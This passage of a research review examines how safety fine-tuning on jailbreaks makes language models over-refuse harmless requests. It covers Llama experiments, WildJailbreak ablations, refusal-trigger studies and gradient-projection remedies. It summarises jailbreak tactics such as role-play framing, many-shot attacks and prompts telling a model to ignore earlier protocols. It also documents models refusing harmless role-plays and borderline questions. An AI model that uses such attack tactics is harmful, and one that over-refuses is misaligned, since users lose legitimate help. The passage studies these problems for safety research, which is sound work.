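Fine-tuning on the 700 examples, less than 2% of the data, stopped most of the attacks that had succeeded. Fine-tuning on the full set stopped slightly more, reducing attack success on WildJailbreak to 1–2%, but it lowered accuracy more on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning.

Selecting prompts by the size of the cliff gives a different set from selecting them by harmful rate. A jailbreak that fools the model completely, so that its reasoning never turns towards refusal, has a high harmful rate but a small cliff. The method favours attacks that the model recognised as harmful but answered anyway. Training on these might cause fewer refusals of harmless requests, because it would strengthen the link between recognising harm and refusing, and would have less need to teach the model new signs of harm. However, a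 harmless prompt would also have a large cliff if the model's reasoning briefly turned towards refusal before it correctly decided to answer. If such a prompt were included in the pool with a refusal as its target, the method would rank it highly.

Yin and colleagues did not measure over-refusal, so they did not test either possibility. They checked MMLU-Pro and the science questions in ARC-Challenge, but neither contains harmless requests that look harmful. In the Llama experiments, after training on jailbreaks alone, the refusal rates for plain harmless prompts and for harmless prompts written like jailbreaks differed by about 40 to 50 points. A steady score on school and university subjects is therefore weak evidence of how the model handles harmless role-plays.

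Yin and colleagues also did not compare their selected examples with 700 randomly chosen ones, so it is unclear how much the selection contributed. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that as few as 10 safety examples were enough to bring out effective refusal in a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. If that holds for the models Yin and colleagues used, almost any 700 jailbreaks paired with refusals might have greatly reduced attack success.

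## Safety data and false refusals in released language models

If a few hundred refusals of almost any kind can change a model that much, some of the over-refusal that follows hard-example training may come from the amount of harmful data rather than its difficulty. Several developers have varied the amount or mix of safety data without ranking it by difficulty. Their results give an idea of how much over-refusal to expect without extra weight on hard examples.

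### Adding safety data to Llama 2

*Llama 2* (2023) reports an early experiment of this kind. Meta's researchers fixed the helpfulness data at about 900,000 examples and trained six versions of the model, adding 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of a pool of about 100,000 safety examples. Annotators had written the safety prompts to try to make a model misbehave, so all the safety data was adversarial to some degree.

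The researchers first scored the answers with two reward models, which learn from human preferences to rate responses. The average safety score rose sharply as the safety data grew, and the average helpfulness score stayed level. But false refusals also increased, and their rate depended heavily on the prompts. On ordinary prompts, the rate rose from 0.006% to 0.05%, or from 1 refusal to 8 in roughly 16,000 prompts. On 210 harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a request for a recipe for Christmas crack (a sweet), it rose from 15% to 27%, or from about 32 refusals to 57.

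With so few borderline prompts, the true rise could be anywhere from about 4 to 20 percentage points. The lowest refusal rate was already 15%, so the added safety data accounts for less than half of the final refusals.

Meta's sample answers show how the change looked to a user. When a user asked for jokes for a comedy roast, the versions trained with up to 10% of the safety data supplied them. The 25% version opened with a refusal and then told some jokes, and the 50% version told none. A request to play a woman with strong opinions about pizza worked until the last increase in safety data, when the model objected to the word "abomination" (for pineapple as a topping) and its helpfulness score fell from 0.81 to 0.04. Another case is less clear-cut because the refusal replaced a wrong answer. The versions with the most safety data wouldn't say how a dessert called "sex in a pan" tastes, but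 the version with none had described it as a spicy Thai dish.

*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports a much steeper effect on Llama-3.1-8B. After training on 256 safety examples whose responses were plain statements of refusal, the model complied with 48% of XSTest's harmless prompts. That fell to 32% with 512 examples, 24% with 1,024, and 16% with 2,048. Compliance with harmful prompts was only 2 or 3% at 256 examples and never exceeded 1% after that. The first few hundred examples therefore produced nearly all the measurable safety, and the rest mostly added false refusals. If the later training prompts resembled the test prompts, few of them can still have been hard for the model, so enough easy examples can apparently cause over-refusal too.

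The form of the response mattered at least as much as the number of examples. When the training responses gave reasons for declining but did not state a refusal, compliance with harmless prompts stayed between 71% and 75% as the number of examples rose from 256 to 1,024, and compliance with harmful prompts was at most 6%. Experiments that train on curt refusals may therefore exaggerate the effect that more or harder safety data would have on a model trained on fuller responses.

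Meta aimed one part of its safety training at difficult cases, partly to limit over-caution. It used context distillation, which puts an instruction such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" before a prompt, collects the model's answer, and then trains the model to give that answer without the instruction. Applied to harmless prompts, this caused false refusals. For example, the model answered "Why do people think I like fried chicken?" with a lecture on stereotypes. The technique also made good answers to adversarial prompts vaguer. Meta therefore used it only on adversarial prompts, and only where the safety reward model scored the new answer higher than the old one. These tended to be prompts the model had answered badly, so the selection mostly left out those it already handled well. Meta supports the selection with reward scores and examples, but does not report false-refusal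 rates with and without it.

### Borderline prompts in Llama 3

A year later, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) treats the false refusal rate as one of two main safety measures, alongside the rate of responses that violate Meta's policies. Besides adversarial prompts, Meta's developers now collected borderline prompts, which closely resemble the adversarial ones but have helpful answers as their targets, so the model has to learn to tell the two apart. The developers adjusted the ratio of adversarial to borderline examples in both supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization. They used a higher proportion of borderline examples in the more challenging risk areas.

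That last choice is directly relevant to hard-example training, because Meta concentrated on difficult areas but added more harmless examples there that closely resemble harmful ones, instead of making only the harmful examples harder. However, Meta describes the ratios only in words and measured the results on internal benchmarks that outsiders can't rerun. Outsiders also can't check its conclusion that quality matters more than quantity, although Meta ran many comparisons.

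Meta also found that the right mix depends on model size. Its 8-billion-parameter models needed a larger share of safety data than its 70-billion-parameter models to reach comparable safety, and their two error rates were harder to balance. Meta attributes this to larger models being better at telling adversarial prompts from borderline ones. If so, the same set of hard attacks should cause more over-refusal in a smaller model. Gupta and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since their 3B model refused more harmless role-plays than their 8B model after the same kind of mixed training, but a comparison of two models is weak evidence.

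One of Meta's fixes seems to have avoided the trade-off. Long-context models are vulnerable to many-shot jailbreaking, in which the attacker fills the prompt with dozens or hundreds of examples of an assistant answering harmful questions. Meta trained on safe responses to such prompts and reports that this largely neutralised attacks with as many as 256 examples, with little or no effect on false refusals. However, Meta had no borderline prompts in the many-shot format, so a model that had learned to refuse any long list of questions and answers would also have passed the false-refusal check.

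Cui and colleagues tested several generations of Llama on OR-Bench, and their results show roughly how the released models changed. The table shows the share of harmless Hard-1K prompts that each model refused, the share of harmful prompts that it did not refuse, and the d′ that these two rates imply. The Llama 3 paper describes the models that Meta released as Llama 3.1.

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts answered | d′ |
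|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 87.4% | 0.4% | 1.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 69.3% | 5.0% | 1.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.0% | 9.0% | 1.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.0% | 30.0% | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6.0% | 21.0% | 2.4 |

From Llama 2 to Llama 3, the small model became less strict but no better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. From Llama 3 to 3.1, it also seems to have improved at telling them apart. Some of this second gain may be an artefact, because Hard-1K's prompts were selected using refusals from a group of models that included Llama-2-70b and Llama-3-70b, and the smaller Llama 2 and Llama 3 models probably refuse many of the same prompts. But Hasan and Biswas found a similar change with what appears to be the full set of 80,000 prompts. Refusals of harmless prompts fell from 11.1% for Llama 3 8B to 3.7% for Llama 3.1 8B, while unsafe answers to about 650 harmful prompts rose from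 two to three.

The table also partly supports Meta's claim about size. The 70B model separates the prompts better than the 8B model, but the 405B model does no better than the 70B. These results don't isolate the effect of borderline data, because Meta changed much else between releases.

### WildJailbreak and what happens without each type of data

The best public evidence on the mix comes from WildJailbreak, the dataset behind many of the results on harmless role-plays. *WildTeaming at Scale* describes its 262,000 prompts, each with a target response:

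- 50,050 plain harmful requests, which GPT-4 wrote across 13 categories of risk.
- 50,050 plain benign requests that use alarming words or touch on sensitive topics, such as how to eliminate the risk of bacteria in home-made sushi.
- 82,728 jailbreaks, made by rewriting the plain harmful requests.
- 78,706 jailbreak-shaped benign prompts, made by rewriting the plain benign requests in the same way. One of them proposes a coded language and tells the model to ignore its earlier protocols, only to ask why left-handed people might face bias at work.

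A language model wrote each jailbreak by rewriting a plain harmful request using two to seven tactics. Jiang and colleagues had extracted these tactics from about 17,000 user prompts, keeping only prompts that got a harmful response from a lightly safety-trained model, which was a mild test of difficulty. Filters then removed rewrites that were off topic or harmless, but nobody ranked the remaining jailbreaks by how often they worked. Each jailbreak has the same target refusal as the plain request it came from, so the response addresses the hidden request rather than the story around it.

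Jiang and colleagues trained a Llama 2 7B base model on 300,000 general examples, with refusals removed, plus 50,000 examples of each type. They then repeated the training without some types. In the table, HarmBench contains plain harmful requests, and DAN ("Do Anything Now") contains jailbreak templates that people wrote and shared online. All figures are percentages.

| Safety data | Attack success, HarmBench | Attack success, DAN | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Benign refused, XSTest | Benign refused, WildJailbreak |
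|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1 | 66.0 | 71.0 | 8.4 | 0.8 |
| All four types | 3.1 | 14.0 | 1.7 | 8.8 | 1.6 |
| Both harmful types | 5.7 | 36.7 | 0.2 | 10.0 | 54.4 |
| Plain, harmful and benign | 1.9 | 43.7 | 57.5 | 6.4 | 1.2 |
| Plain harmful | 5.0 | 49.3 | 58.2 | 10.4 | 2.0 |
| Jailbreaks and their benign counterparts | 20.8 | 16.0 | 2.5 | 6.8 | 2.8 |
| Jailbreaks | 32.1 | 44.3 | 1.0 | 7.2 | 54.8 |

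Refusal jumped to about 54% only in the two runs that included jailbreaks without their benign counterparts. Training on plain harmful requests didn't cause the jump, but 58.2% of WildJailbreak's attacks still succeeded afterward. Adding the benign counterparts to the jailbreaks cut refusal of harmless role-plays from 54.8% to 2.8%, while attack success on the same kind of prompt rose from 1.0% to 2.5%.

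That improvement comes partly from the model better distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, not only from a looser refusal threshold. The two rates imply a d′ (a measure of that ability) of about 2.2 after training on jailbreaks alone and 3.9 after training with the counterparts as well. If the second model were strict enough to bring attack success back down to 1.0%, it would still refuse only about 6% of the harmless role-plays.

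These results look better than they should because the training and test prompts came from the same process. Tests from other sources are more informative, and on those, surprisingly, adding benign examples made the model safer. With jailbreaks alone, 44.3% of the DAN attacks succeeded, compared with 16.0% when the benign counterparts were added. In all three such comparisons in the table (plain data, jailbreak data and both together), adding benign examples lowered attack success on both HarmBench and DAN. If benign data merely made a model more willing to answer, attack success should have risen. The model that saw only harmful jailbreaks probably learned to recognise WildJailbreak's style of writing, which is little use against a template in another style. When both harmful and benign prompts were in that style, the model had to learn something about the request.

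Hardly any of this shows up on XSTest, where the refusal rate stays between 6.4% and 10.4% in all seven runs, a difference of ten prompts out of 250.

Training on sophisticated attacks also did not fully teach the model to refuse simple ones. The model trained on jailbreaks alone still answered 32.1% of the plain harmful requests in HarmBench. Adding plain data to the jailbreaks and their counterparts lowered the figure from 20.8% to 3.1%. This risk is greatest when training starts from a base model, as it did here, but developers who mine hard examples usually start from a model that already refuses plain requests.

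*WildTeaming at Scale* reports that 2,000 safety examples markedly improved safety, but that raising the rate of satisfactory responses to about 95% took up to 60,000, mixed with 150,000 general examples. That rate averages how often the model handles harmful prompts safely and how often it answers benign ones. The result shows that a large balanced dataset can improve overall performance, but not whether the additional examples reduced unsafe responses, false refusals, or both.

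The same data has worked less well in other experiments. When Gupta and colleagues mixed about 1,200 jailbreaks one for one with benign counterparts, their models still refused far more harmless role-plays than before. In *Command-V*, Wang, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) trained small adapters (modules that adjust a model's internal activity) on 10,000 of WildJailbreak's harmful and benign jailbreak-style prompts. On Llama 3.1 8B, attack success fell from 36.9% to 28.6%, and over-refusal rose from 1.4% to 2.3%, or two more refusals out of 221 prompts. On Llama 3.2 3B, attack success fell further, from 31.3% to 12.2%, but over-refusal rose from 3.2% to 8.6%.

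These models had already received safety training, whereas Jiang and colleagues started from a base model and trained it on fifty thousand examples of each type. Either difference might explain why their mixture worked so well. Measured refusal rates also depend on how refusals are judged. For the same 3B model before any extra training, on nearly the same benign prompts, Gupta and colleagues recorded 14.3% refusal, while Wang and colleagues counted 3.2% by hand. Changes within a study are therefore more reliable than comparisons of rates between studies.

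### Why two surveys of models disagree

Surveys of released models seem to contradict each other. OR-Bench reports a rank correlation of 0.89 between over-refusal and safety, which suggests a strong trade-off. In their 2026 audit, Hasan and Biswas found a correlation of −0.032 between over-refusal and harm, and they call the two failures "effectively orthogonal". Reversing the sign to match OR-Bench's use of safety rather than harm gives 0.032.

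The result evidently does not come from the selection of prompts in Hard-1K, even though they were chosen because particular models refused them. Cui and colleagues also publish refusal rates on all 80,000 prompts for 20 of their 32 models, and the rank correlation for those 20 is 0.88.

The type of correlation matters more. A rank correlation uses only the order of the models, while the audit's ordinary (Pearson) correlation also depends on the size of the differences between them, so one extreme model can change it a great deal. Airavata-7B is such a model. It refuses 40.7% of harmless prompts, while no other model refuses more than 11.2%, and it also has a fairly high rate of unsafe answers. Recalculating from the published rates gives the following correlations, where a positive number means that models that refuse more harmless prompts tend to be safer.

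| Models | Rank correlation | Ordinary correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues, 20 models on 80,000 prompts | 0.88 | 0.58 |
| Hasan and Biswas, 21 models | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Hasan and Biswas, without Airavata-7B | 0.39 | 0.40 |

Without Airavata, the ordinary correlations are 0.58 and 0.40, a gap that could easily be chance with about 20 models in each study. So the audit does show a moderate trade-off, but including this one unusual model obscures it. The rank correlations still differ by more than chance would readily explain.

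Part of the remaining difference comes from how the studies define safety. Cui and colleagues count a model as safe when it refuses a harmful prompt, so both of their measures are refusal rates, and a general tendency to refuse raises both. Hasan and Biswas count only unsafe content as a failure, so a model can also pass by giving a harmless answer. The gap is large for models tested in both studies. Llama 3.1 8B failed to refuse 9.0% of OR-Bench's harmful prompts but gave unsafe answers to only 0.46% in the audit, and for Qwen-1.5-7B the figures are 15.0% and 4.3%. Under the audit's definition, a model that rarely refuses anything can still score as very safe, as the Qwen 2.5 models do.

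Harmful compliance is also harder to judge than over-refusal. The audit's two judge models agreed almost perfectly on over-refusal (a correlation of 0.99) but poorly on harmful compliance (0.36). If the disagreement is random error, even a perfect correlation between the two failures would be measured as only about 0.6.

The result of a survey also depends on which models it includes. If the models all separate harmful from harmless requests equally well and differ only in strictness, the stricter ones will refuse more of both, and the survey will find a strong trade-off. If they differ mainly in how well they separate the two, the better models will make fewer errors of both kinds, so over-refusal and harmful compliance will rise and fall together. If the models differ in both ways, the correlation can be near zero. OR-Bench drew its 32 models from eight families, mostly from large developers,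 with the Claude models of the time at the strict end and the Mistral models at the permissive end. The audit covered only models with public parameters, including small regional ones such as Airavata, which probably vary more in how well their safety training worked.

Hundreds of decisions shape a released model, and its developer has usually adjusted the data mix until the rates of unsafe answers and false refusals both looked acceptable, as Meta did with Llama 3. A strong correlation between safety and refusal across released models may therefore reflect how cautious each company wants to be, and it does not mean that making one of those models safer must make it refuse more. In the WildJailbreak runs, adding benign counterparts to the jailbreaks reduced both refusals of harmless role-plays and the success of outside attacks, an effect that a survey of released models could not have shown.

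The same change can increase false refusals by different amounts in different models. When Cui and colleagues added a system prompt that asked for safe behaviour, GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusal rate rose by about 35 percentage points on harmful prompts and 55 points on harmless ones. Mistral Large's rose by about 20 points on harmful prompts and only 10 on harmless ones.

### Refusals in current systems

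False refusals in the newest systems are harder to trace to the training data, because a separate filter, rather than the model, may have blocked the request. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers one model released in two forms. Fable is for general use and has stricter safeguards on biology and cybersecurity than Mythos, which is for vetted users. Anthropic calls the model's results on its standard safety evaluations mixed compared with those of Mythos 5, and says that Fable's separate filters still block some harmless uses. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the versions released in November.

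With this arrangement, researchers could give both forms the same harmless questions about biology or computer security. Any extra refusals by Fable would come from its safeguards, since the underlying model is the same. Refusals that both forms share would be better evidence about safety training, though Mythos's more permissive safeguards could still cause some of them.

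## Why refusal spreads from attacks to harmless requests

In *WildTeaming at Scale*, training on jailbreaks made a model refuse most harmless role-plays, and adding harmless counterparts nearly eliminated the problem. This result doesn't explain why training on attacks affects requests that contain none, but researchers have offered two explanations. The first is based on harmless wording that accompanies harmful wording in the training data, and the second on gradients, the directions in which training examples push the model's parameters. The two are compatible, since prompts with similar wording probably have similar gradients, but only the second gives a formula for the effect of changing an example's weight.

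### Refusal triggers

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi et al., 2026) defines a refusal trigger as what remains of a harmful training prompt after the explicitly harmful wording is removed. Its example is a request for help with a fake testimonial video, in which actors pose as genuine customers. Making a video, promoting a product and asking "can you help me" are all harmless, but in the training data they are followed by a refusal, so the model may learn to refuse harmless requests that contain them.

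To find the triggers, Xue and colleagues had GPT-4o list the harmless events in each harmful prompt and write a harmless version that kept them all. For example, a request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request to open one and retrieve documents legally. If GPT-4o declined to answer the harmless version, they repeated the process. GPT-4o also rewrote each trigger at three levels of decreasing similarity. Level 1 kept every detail in new words, level 2 could drop one detail, and level 3 could drop any number. At level 3, the filing cabinet request became a question about safely obtaining documents from an office.

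Xue and colleagues then trained two models, Llama 2 chat and a Llama 3 model modified to stop refusing, to refuse the original harmful prompts. The table gives the percentage of harmless prompts that each model refused. In the mixed runs, harmless examples carried 80% of the weight in the loss.

| Harmless prompt | Llama 3, before | Llama 3, refusals only | Llama 3, mixed | Llama 2, before | Llama 2, refusals only | Llama 2, mixed |
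|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 3.6 | 100.0 | 71.4 | 22.2 | 94.7 | 66.9 |
| Level 1 | 3.2 | 100.0 | 70.6 | 16.6 | 94.4 | 66.1 |
| Level 2 | 3.2 | 99.6 | 64.3 | 14.9 | 92.0 | 62.3 |
| Level 3 | 2.0 | 96.4 | 45.4 | 3.2 | 61.9 | 31.7 |

Refusal falls as the wording moves away from the harmful original, as the trigger account predicts. The effect of training is less gradual than this suggests, though, because Llama 2 already refused the triggers more often than the rewrites before training. In the mixed run, its refusal rate rose by 45 points for the triggers, 50 for level 1 rewrites, 47 for level 2 and 29 for level 3, so similarity made a clear difference only once a rewrite had lost several details.

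If triggers cause over-refusal, harmless training data should reduce it most when it contains them. Xue and colleagues tested this by comparing 248 trigger-based prompts, paired with helpful answers, with about 22,000 ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. The Llama 3 model refused 99.9% of OR-Bench's hard harmless prompts when trained with Alpaca and 59.2% when trained with the trigger-based prompts. Attack success on HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests, was 0.0% with Alpaca and 2.1% with the trigger-based prompts. Xue and colleagues also say their method brings refusals below the original model's rate, but this contradicts their own figures, in which the original model refused only 16.8% of the hard prompts.

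The Alpaca run is a suspiciously poor baseline. It refused 95.8% of grade-school maths problems, which share almost no wording with requests for burglary or fraud, so the model seems to have started refusing nearly everything. Lu and colleagues trained on a similar amount of Alpaca data and got much milder over-refusal. A fairer test is to replace the triggers in the training data with rewrites of those same triggers. Refusal of ordinary questions from the Koala dataset then rose from 21.1% to 54.6% with level 2 rewrites and 60.3% with level 3, while attack success on another test fell from 8.0% to about 4%. Closely matched harmless examples evidently limit refusal more than loosely matched ones, but leave the model slightly less safe.

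Evidence from other methods also supports a role for cues. In *DeShortcut-Align*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) masked each word of a harmful prompt and measured how much the probability of refusal changed. A word with a large effect may be a false cue, or it may be what makes the request harmful. They therefore had a model write harmless requests that kept the words with the largest effects, and added these to the training data with helpful answers. Combined with a second measure to reduce dependence on the chat template (the fixed text that marks whose turn it is), this cut over-refusal by more than 58% on models with 7 and 14 billion parameters.

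The harmless role-plays in the experiment by Gupta and colleagues suggest that framing can also act as a cue. A long role-play jailbreak may contain hundreds of harmless words and one harmful request, so it has many more possible triggers for refusal than a plain request does. If such jailbreaks also break a model most often, mining hard examples would fill the training data with these triggers, whereas mining gibberish attacks would not.

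One result suggests that a cue can cause false alarms even if it never appeared in the training data. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), a detector trained on plain harmful requests fired on 78% of provocative but harmless prompts when they were wrapped in a jailbreak template. The detector had not been trained on wrapped attacks, so something else must have linked the template with harm. Adding wrapped harmless prompts to its training data cut the rate to zero, and it still caught every wrapped attack. The false alarms are compatible with a gradient-based account, which measures how much training on one prompt affects another, whatever the two have in common.

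### The pull of a harmful example

Lu and colleagues gave an early version of the gradient account. They estimated how strongly training on one prompt changes the model's next-token scores on another, using 25 harmful prompts, 25 harmless prompts that looked harmful and 25 ordinary ones. The link between the harmful and harmful-looking prompts was strong and stayed roughly constant throughout safety training. Their measure gives the size of the effect but not its direction.

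Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, supply the direction. Take a harmless prompt x, a helpful answer to it and a refusal. The model's preference for refusing is

m = log p(refusal | x) − log p(helpful answer | x)

Let g_refuse be the gradient of the loss when the refusal is the target, g_help the gradient when the helpful answer is the target, and ḡ the average gradient of the harmful training examples. Loss is the negative of log probability, so the gradient of m is g_help − g_refuse. A training step on the harmful examples moves the parameters by −ηḡ, where η is the learning rate. For a small enough step, the change in m is the inner product of its gradient with that movement:

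change in m ≈ η ⟨g_refuse − g_help, ḡ⟩

The inner product multiplies matching components and adds the results. Suppose the model has only two parameters, with g_refuse = (1, 0.2), g_help = (0.1, 0.9) and ḡ = (1, 0). Then g_refuse − g_help = (0.9, −0.7), and its inner product with ḡ is 0.9 × 1 + (−0.7) × 0 = 0.9. One step on harmful examples therefore raises the preference for refusing this harmless prompt by 0.9η, even though no training example showed a refusal of it.

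If the training data includes the harmless prompt x with its helpful answer, a step on that example changes m in the opposite direction, by η(0.9 × 0.1 − 0.7 × 0.9) = −0.54η. With equal weights, the two steps together still raise m by 0.36η, so the model can drift towards refusing a prompt that it has been taught to answer.

The harmful examples have a large effect partly because their gradients point in similar directions and so add up. Chen and colleagues put the gradients of 200 examples into a matrix and used singular value decomposition to find the directions that account for most of the gradients' total squared length. Ten directions accounted for 78% of this total for harmful prompts paired with refusals, but only 29% for ordinary prompts paired with helpful answers. They call the space spanned by these few refusal directions the low-rank refusal subspace.

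Repetitive refusals explain some of this. When Chen and colleagues gave the ordinary prompts the same refusals as targets, the figure rose from 29% to 57%, more than half of the way to the 78% for harmful prompts. After they subtracted each group's average gradient, the figure was 59% for harmful prompts with refusals, 32% for ordinary prompts with refusals and 24% for ordinary prompts with helpful answers. So the harmful prompts raise the figure beyond the effect of the responses' wording, although this may be partly because collections of harmful requests also tend to be repetitive.

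### Projecting away the refusal directions

Chen and colleagues propose a remedy called GOAL. Before training, it extracts the ten main directions of the harmful gradients. At each training step, it removes any component along those directions from the gradients of borderline harmless examples and leaves all other gradients unchanged. In the two-parameter example, the refusal direction is the first axis, so g_help changes from (0.1, 0.9) to (0, 0.9).

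Weakening a helpful example's gradient can make the model less inclined to refuse. The removed component, 0.1 along the first axis, makes the helpful answer slightly more likely, but it makes a refusal much more likely, because the refusal's gradient along that axis is 1. Without that component, a step on the helpful example lowers m by 0.63η instead of 0.54η. GOAL doesn't change the harmful examples' gradients, so their pull of 0.9η remains. Giving those examples less weight would reduce the pull directly, but it made the model less safe when Chen and colleagues tried it.

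The second part is a contrastive loss on the model's final-layer activations. It pulls harmful prompts towards each other, does the same for borderline harmless prompts, and pushes the two groups apart. The loss gives more weight to pairs that the model separates badly, so GOAL also concentrates on hard cases, but it draws them from both sides of the boundary.

Chen and colleagues trained three chat models on 200 harmful prompts, 200 ordinary ones and 100 borderline harmless ones, half of them from OR-Bench's hard set. The hard OR-Bench prompts in the test were not in the training data, and no training prompts came from OKTest. The table gives percentages.

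| Model and training | Hard OR-Bench prompts answered | OKTest prompts answered | Safe responses, JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, before | 62.3 | 64.0 | 90 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 58.1 | 74.7 | 96 |
| Projection only | 66.0 | 85.3 | 96 |
| Contrastive loss only | 64.0 | 82.0 | 95 |
| GOAL | 70.1 | 87.3 | 97 |
| Llama 2 7B, before | 26.5 | 76.0 | 96 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0 | 92.3 | 96 |
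| Projection only | 72.0 | 94.0 | 95 |
| Contrastive loss only | 69.0 | 93.7 | 96 |
| GOAL | 77.0 | 97.0 | 96 |
| Llama 2 13B, before | 20.0 | 72.0 | 96 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 59.0 | 94.0 | 97 |
| Projection only | 70.0 | 94.0 | 97 |
| Contrastive loss only | 66.0 | 92.0 | 96 |
| GOAL | 73.0 | 97.0 | 97 |

GOAL beat ordinary fine-tuning on the same data in every case, with no loss of safety. Each of its two parts helped on the hard prompts, and using both helped more. Three human annotators, who didn't know which model had written each response, found that refusals on 200 borderline prompts fell from 21.5% with ordinary fine-tuning to 10.0% with GOAL.

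For the two Llama models, though, most of the improvement on the hard prompts came from the 100 borderline examples rather than the projection. The projection also accounts for only 8% to 17% of the total fall in average refusal preference across the three models. On Llama 2 7B, for example, the average fell from 0.215 to −0.093 with ordinary fine-tuning and to −0.118 with the projection added. The newer Qwen3-8B already answered 84.4% of the hard OR-Bench prompts, and this rose to 86.0% with ordinary fine-tuning and 86.1% with GOAL.

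*Discern Truth from Falsehood* reports larger gains from a contrastive loss applied before safety training. Lu and colleagues used 250 harmless questions from XSTest and 500 harmful prompts to separate the model's representations of the two kinds in a middle layer. After the same safety training as before, Qwen2.5-7B answered 71% of OR-Bench's harmless prompts instead of 34%, and Llama 3 8B answered 85% instead of 59%. Safety fell by one or two points. When the researchers instead added the same 250 questions to the safety training data with helpful answers, Qwen answered 53% and Llama 59%. The contrastive loss also lowered answer quality on ordinary instructions, where a judge model preferred the new models' answers to the originals' in about 46% of comparisons.

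To check that the refusal directions matter in GOAL, Chen and colleagues ran a control that projected away ten random directions instead. Llama 2 7B then answered 59.7% of the hard OR-Bench prompts, 6 points fewer than with ordinary fine-tuning. This is puzzling because removing ten random directions should have changed almost nothing. The trained part of the model has over a million parameters, so those directions should contain less than a thousandth of 1% of a gradient's squared length. Random variation between training runs is an unlikely explanation, since results for ordinary fine-tuning varied by less than a point across five seeds. Something else probably differed in the control run. The unexplained drop is as large as the 6-point gain from projecting away the refusal directions, so the case for the projection would be stronger if another group repeated both runs.

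### How far the gradient account holds

The formula for the change in m is a first-order approximation, which treats the model as linear over one step. Some earlier work suggests this is reasonable for fine-tuning. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) tested 14 language tasks in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* and found that fine-tuning often behaves like a linear model with fixed features, particularly when the task is framed as filling in a missing word. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports that the pattern of influence between examples hardly changes direction while a large language model trains, with a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the starting pattern.

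Chen and colleagues' direct check is less encouraging. They took steps along the average harmful gradient and compared the predicted change in m with the actual change for 200 borderline harmless prompts. The rank correlation was 0.37 for Gemma, 0.24 for Llama 2 7B and 0.35 for Llama 2 13B. The predictions therefore contain some information, but they are poor at identifying which harmless prompts will be most affected. This is surprising because a first-order formula should be most accurate for such a small step. Rounding may partly explain it, since the models were trained in 16-bit arithmetic and a single plain gradient step may change the parameters by less than that format can record.

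The check also casts doubt on how much a few directions can explain. Chen and colleagues split the inner product into a part inside the refusal subspace and a part outside it. They prove that a small enough step raises m whenever the inside part is positive and larger than the outside part. They found that this condition held for 70% to 84% of prompts. They argue that the outside part should be relatively small because the subspace contains most of the harmful gradient. But the median ratio of the inside part to the outside part was only 1.16 to 1.25, so for a typical prompt the outside part was at least 80% as large as the inside part.

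Their other evidence comes from the internal activity of Llama 2 7B. In two-dimensional plots of this activity, harmful and borderline harmless prompts are separate at layer 13 and increasingly mixed in later layers. Groups that overlap in two dimensions may still be well separated in the thousands of dimensions of the full activity, so Chen and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on the full activity at several layers to tell the two groups apart. Its AUC was 0.858 at layer 13 and 0.678 at layer 29, so the overlap is not just an artefact of the plots.

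The overlap could be a result of over-refusal instead of its cause. Llama 2 7B refused almost three quarters of the hard OR-Bench prompts before this training, and the last layers mostly prepare the next word. If the model is about to begin a refusal in both cases, its activity in those layers should look similar. The same objection applies to a measurement by Xue and colleagues, who found that the harmless questions a trained model refused were closer to the triggers in its internal activity than the harmless questions it answered.

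These experiments all used fairly small models, with at most 14 billion parameters. Meta's experience with Llama 3 suggests that refusal may spread less to harmless prompts in larger models. The prompts are also a poor match for hard-example mining. Chen and colleagues' harmless prompts had alarming words or topics rather than jailbreak framing, and their models already refused nearly all harmful requests of the kind in the training data.

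### Weighting the hard attacks

Chen and colleagues average all harmful examples together, but the formula extends easily to weighted ones. Let d = g_refuse − g_help for a harmless prompt. Let ḡ_hard and ḡ_easy be the average gradients of hard and easy attacks, and let h be the share of the harmful weight that goes to the hard ones. Then

change in m ≈ η ⟨d, h · ḡ_hard + (1 − h) · ḡ_easy⟩

With the total weight fixed, raising h by a small amount δ shifts weight from easy attacks to hard ones and adds ηδ ⟨d, ḡ_hard − ḡ_easy⟩ to over-refusal. Over-refusal therefore rises only if the hard attacks' gradients have a larger inner product with d than the easy attacks' gradients do. If a developer instead adds weight to the hard attacks without taking any from the easy ones, over-refusal rises whenever the hard attacks' inner product with d is positive. This increase comes from putting more total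 weight on harmful requests, so adding weight to easy attacks could also cause it.

With d = (0.9, −0.7) as before, an easy attack with gradient (1, 0) has a pull of 0.9. A hard role-play attack might have gradient (1.4, 0) and a pull of 1.26, so raising the hard attack's weight h from 0.5 to 0.8 would raise the average pull from 1.08 to 1.19. A hard gibberish attack might have gradient (0.8, 0.9), which is also longer than the easy attack's but has a pull of only 0.09. In that case, the same increase in h would lower the average pull from 0.50 to 0.25.

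Hard attacks should usually have longer gradients than easy ones, because the loss pushes harder toward a refusal to which the model assigns a low probability. If the gradients point in the same direction, upweighting hard attacks has the same effect as more ordinary refusal training. The model refuses more attacks and more harmless prompts, and a developer could get the same trade-off by adding easy attacks. Hard attacks can produce a worse trade-off than easy ones only if their gradients point in a different direction. The results from Gupta and colleagues' 3B model look like the effect of more refusal training, while the weaker evidence from their 8B model hints at a difference in direction.

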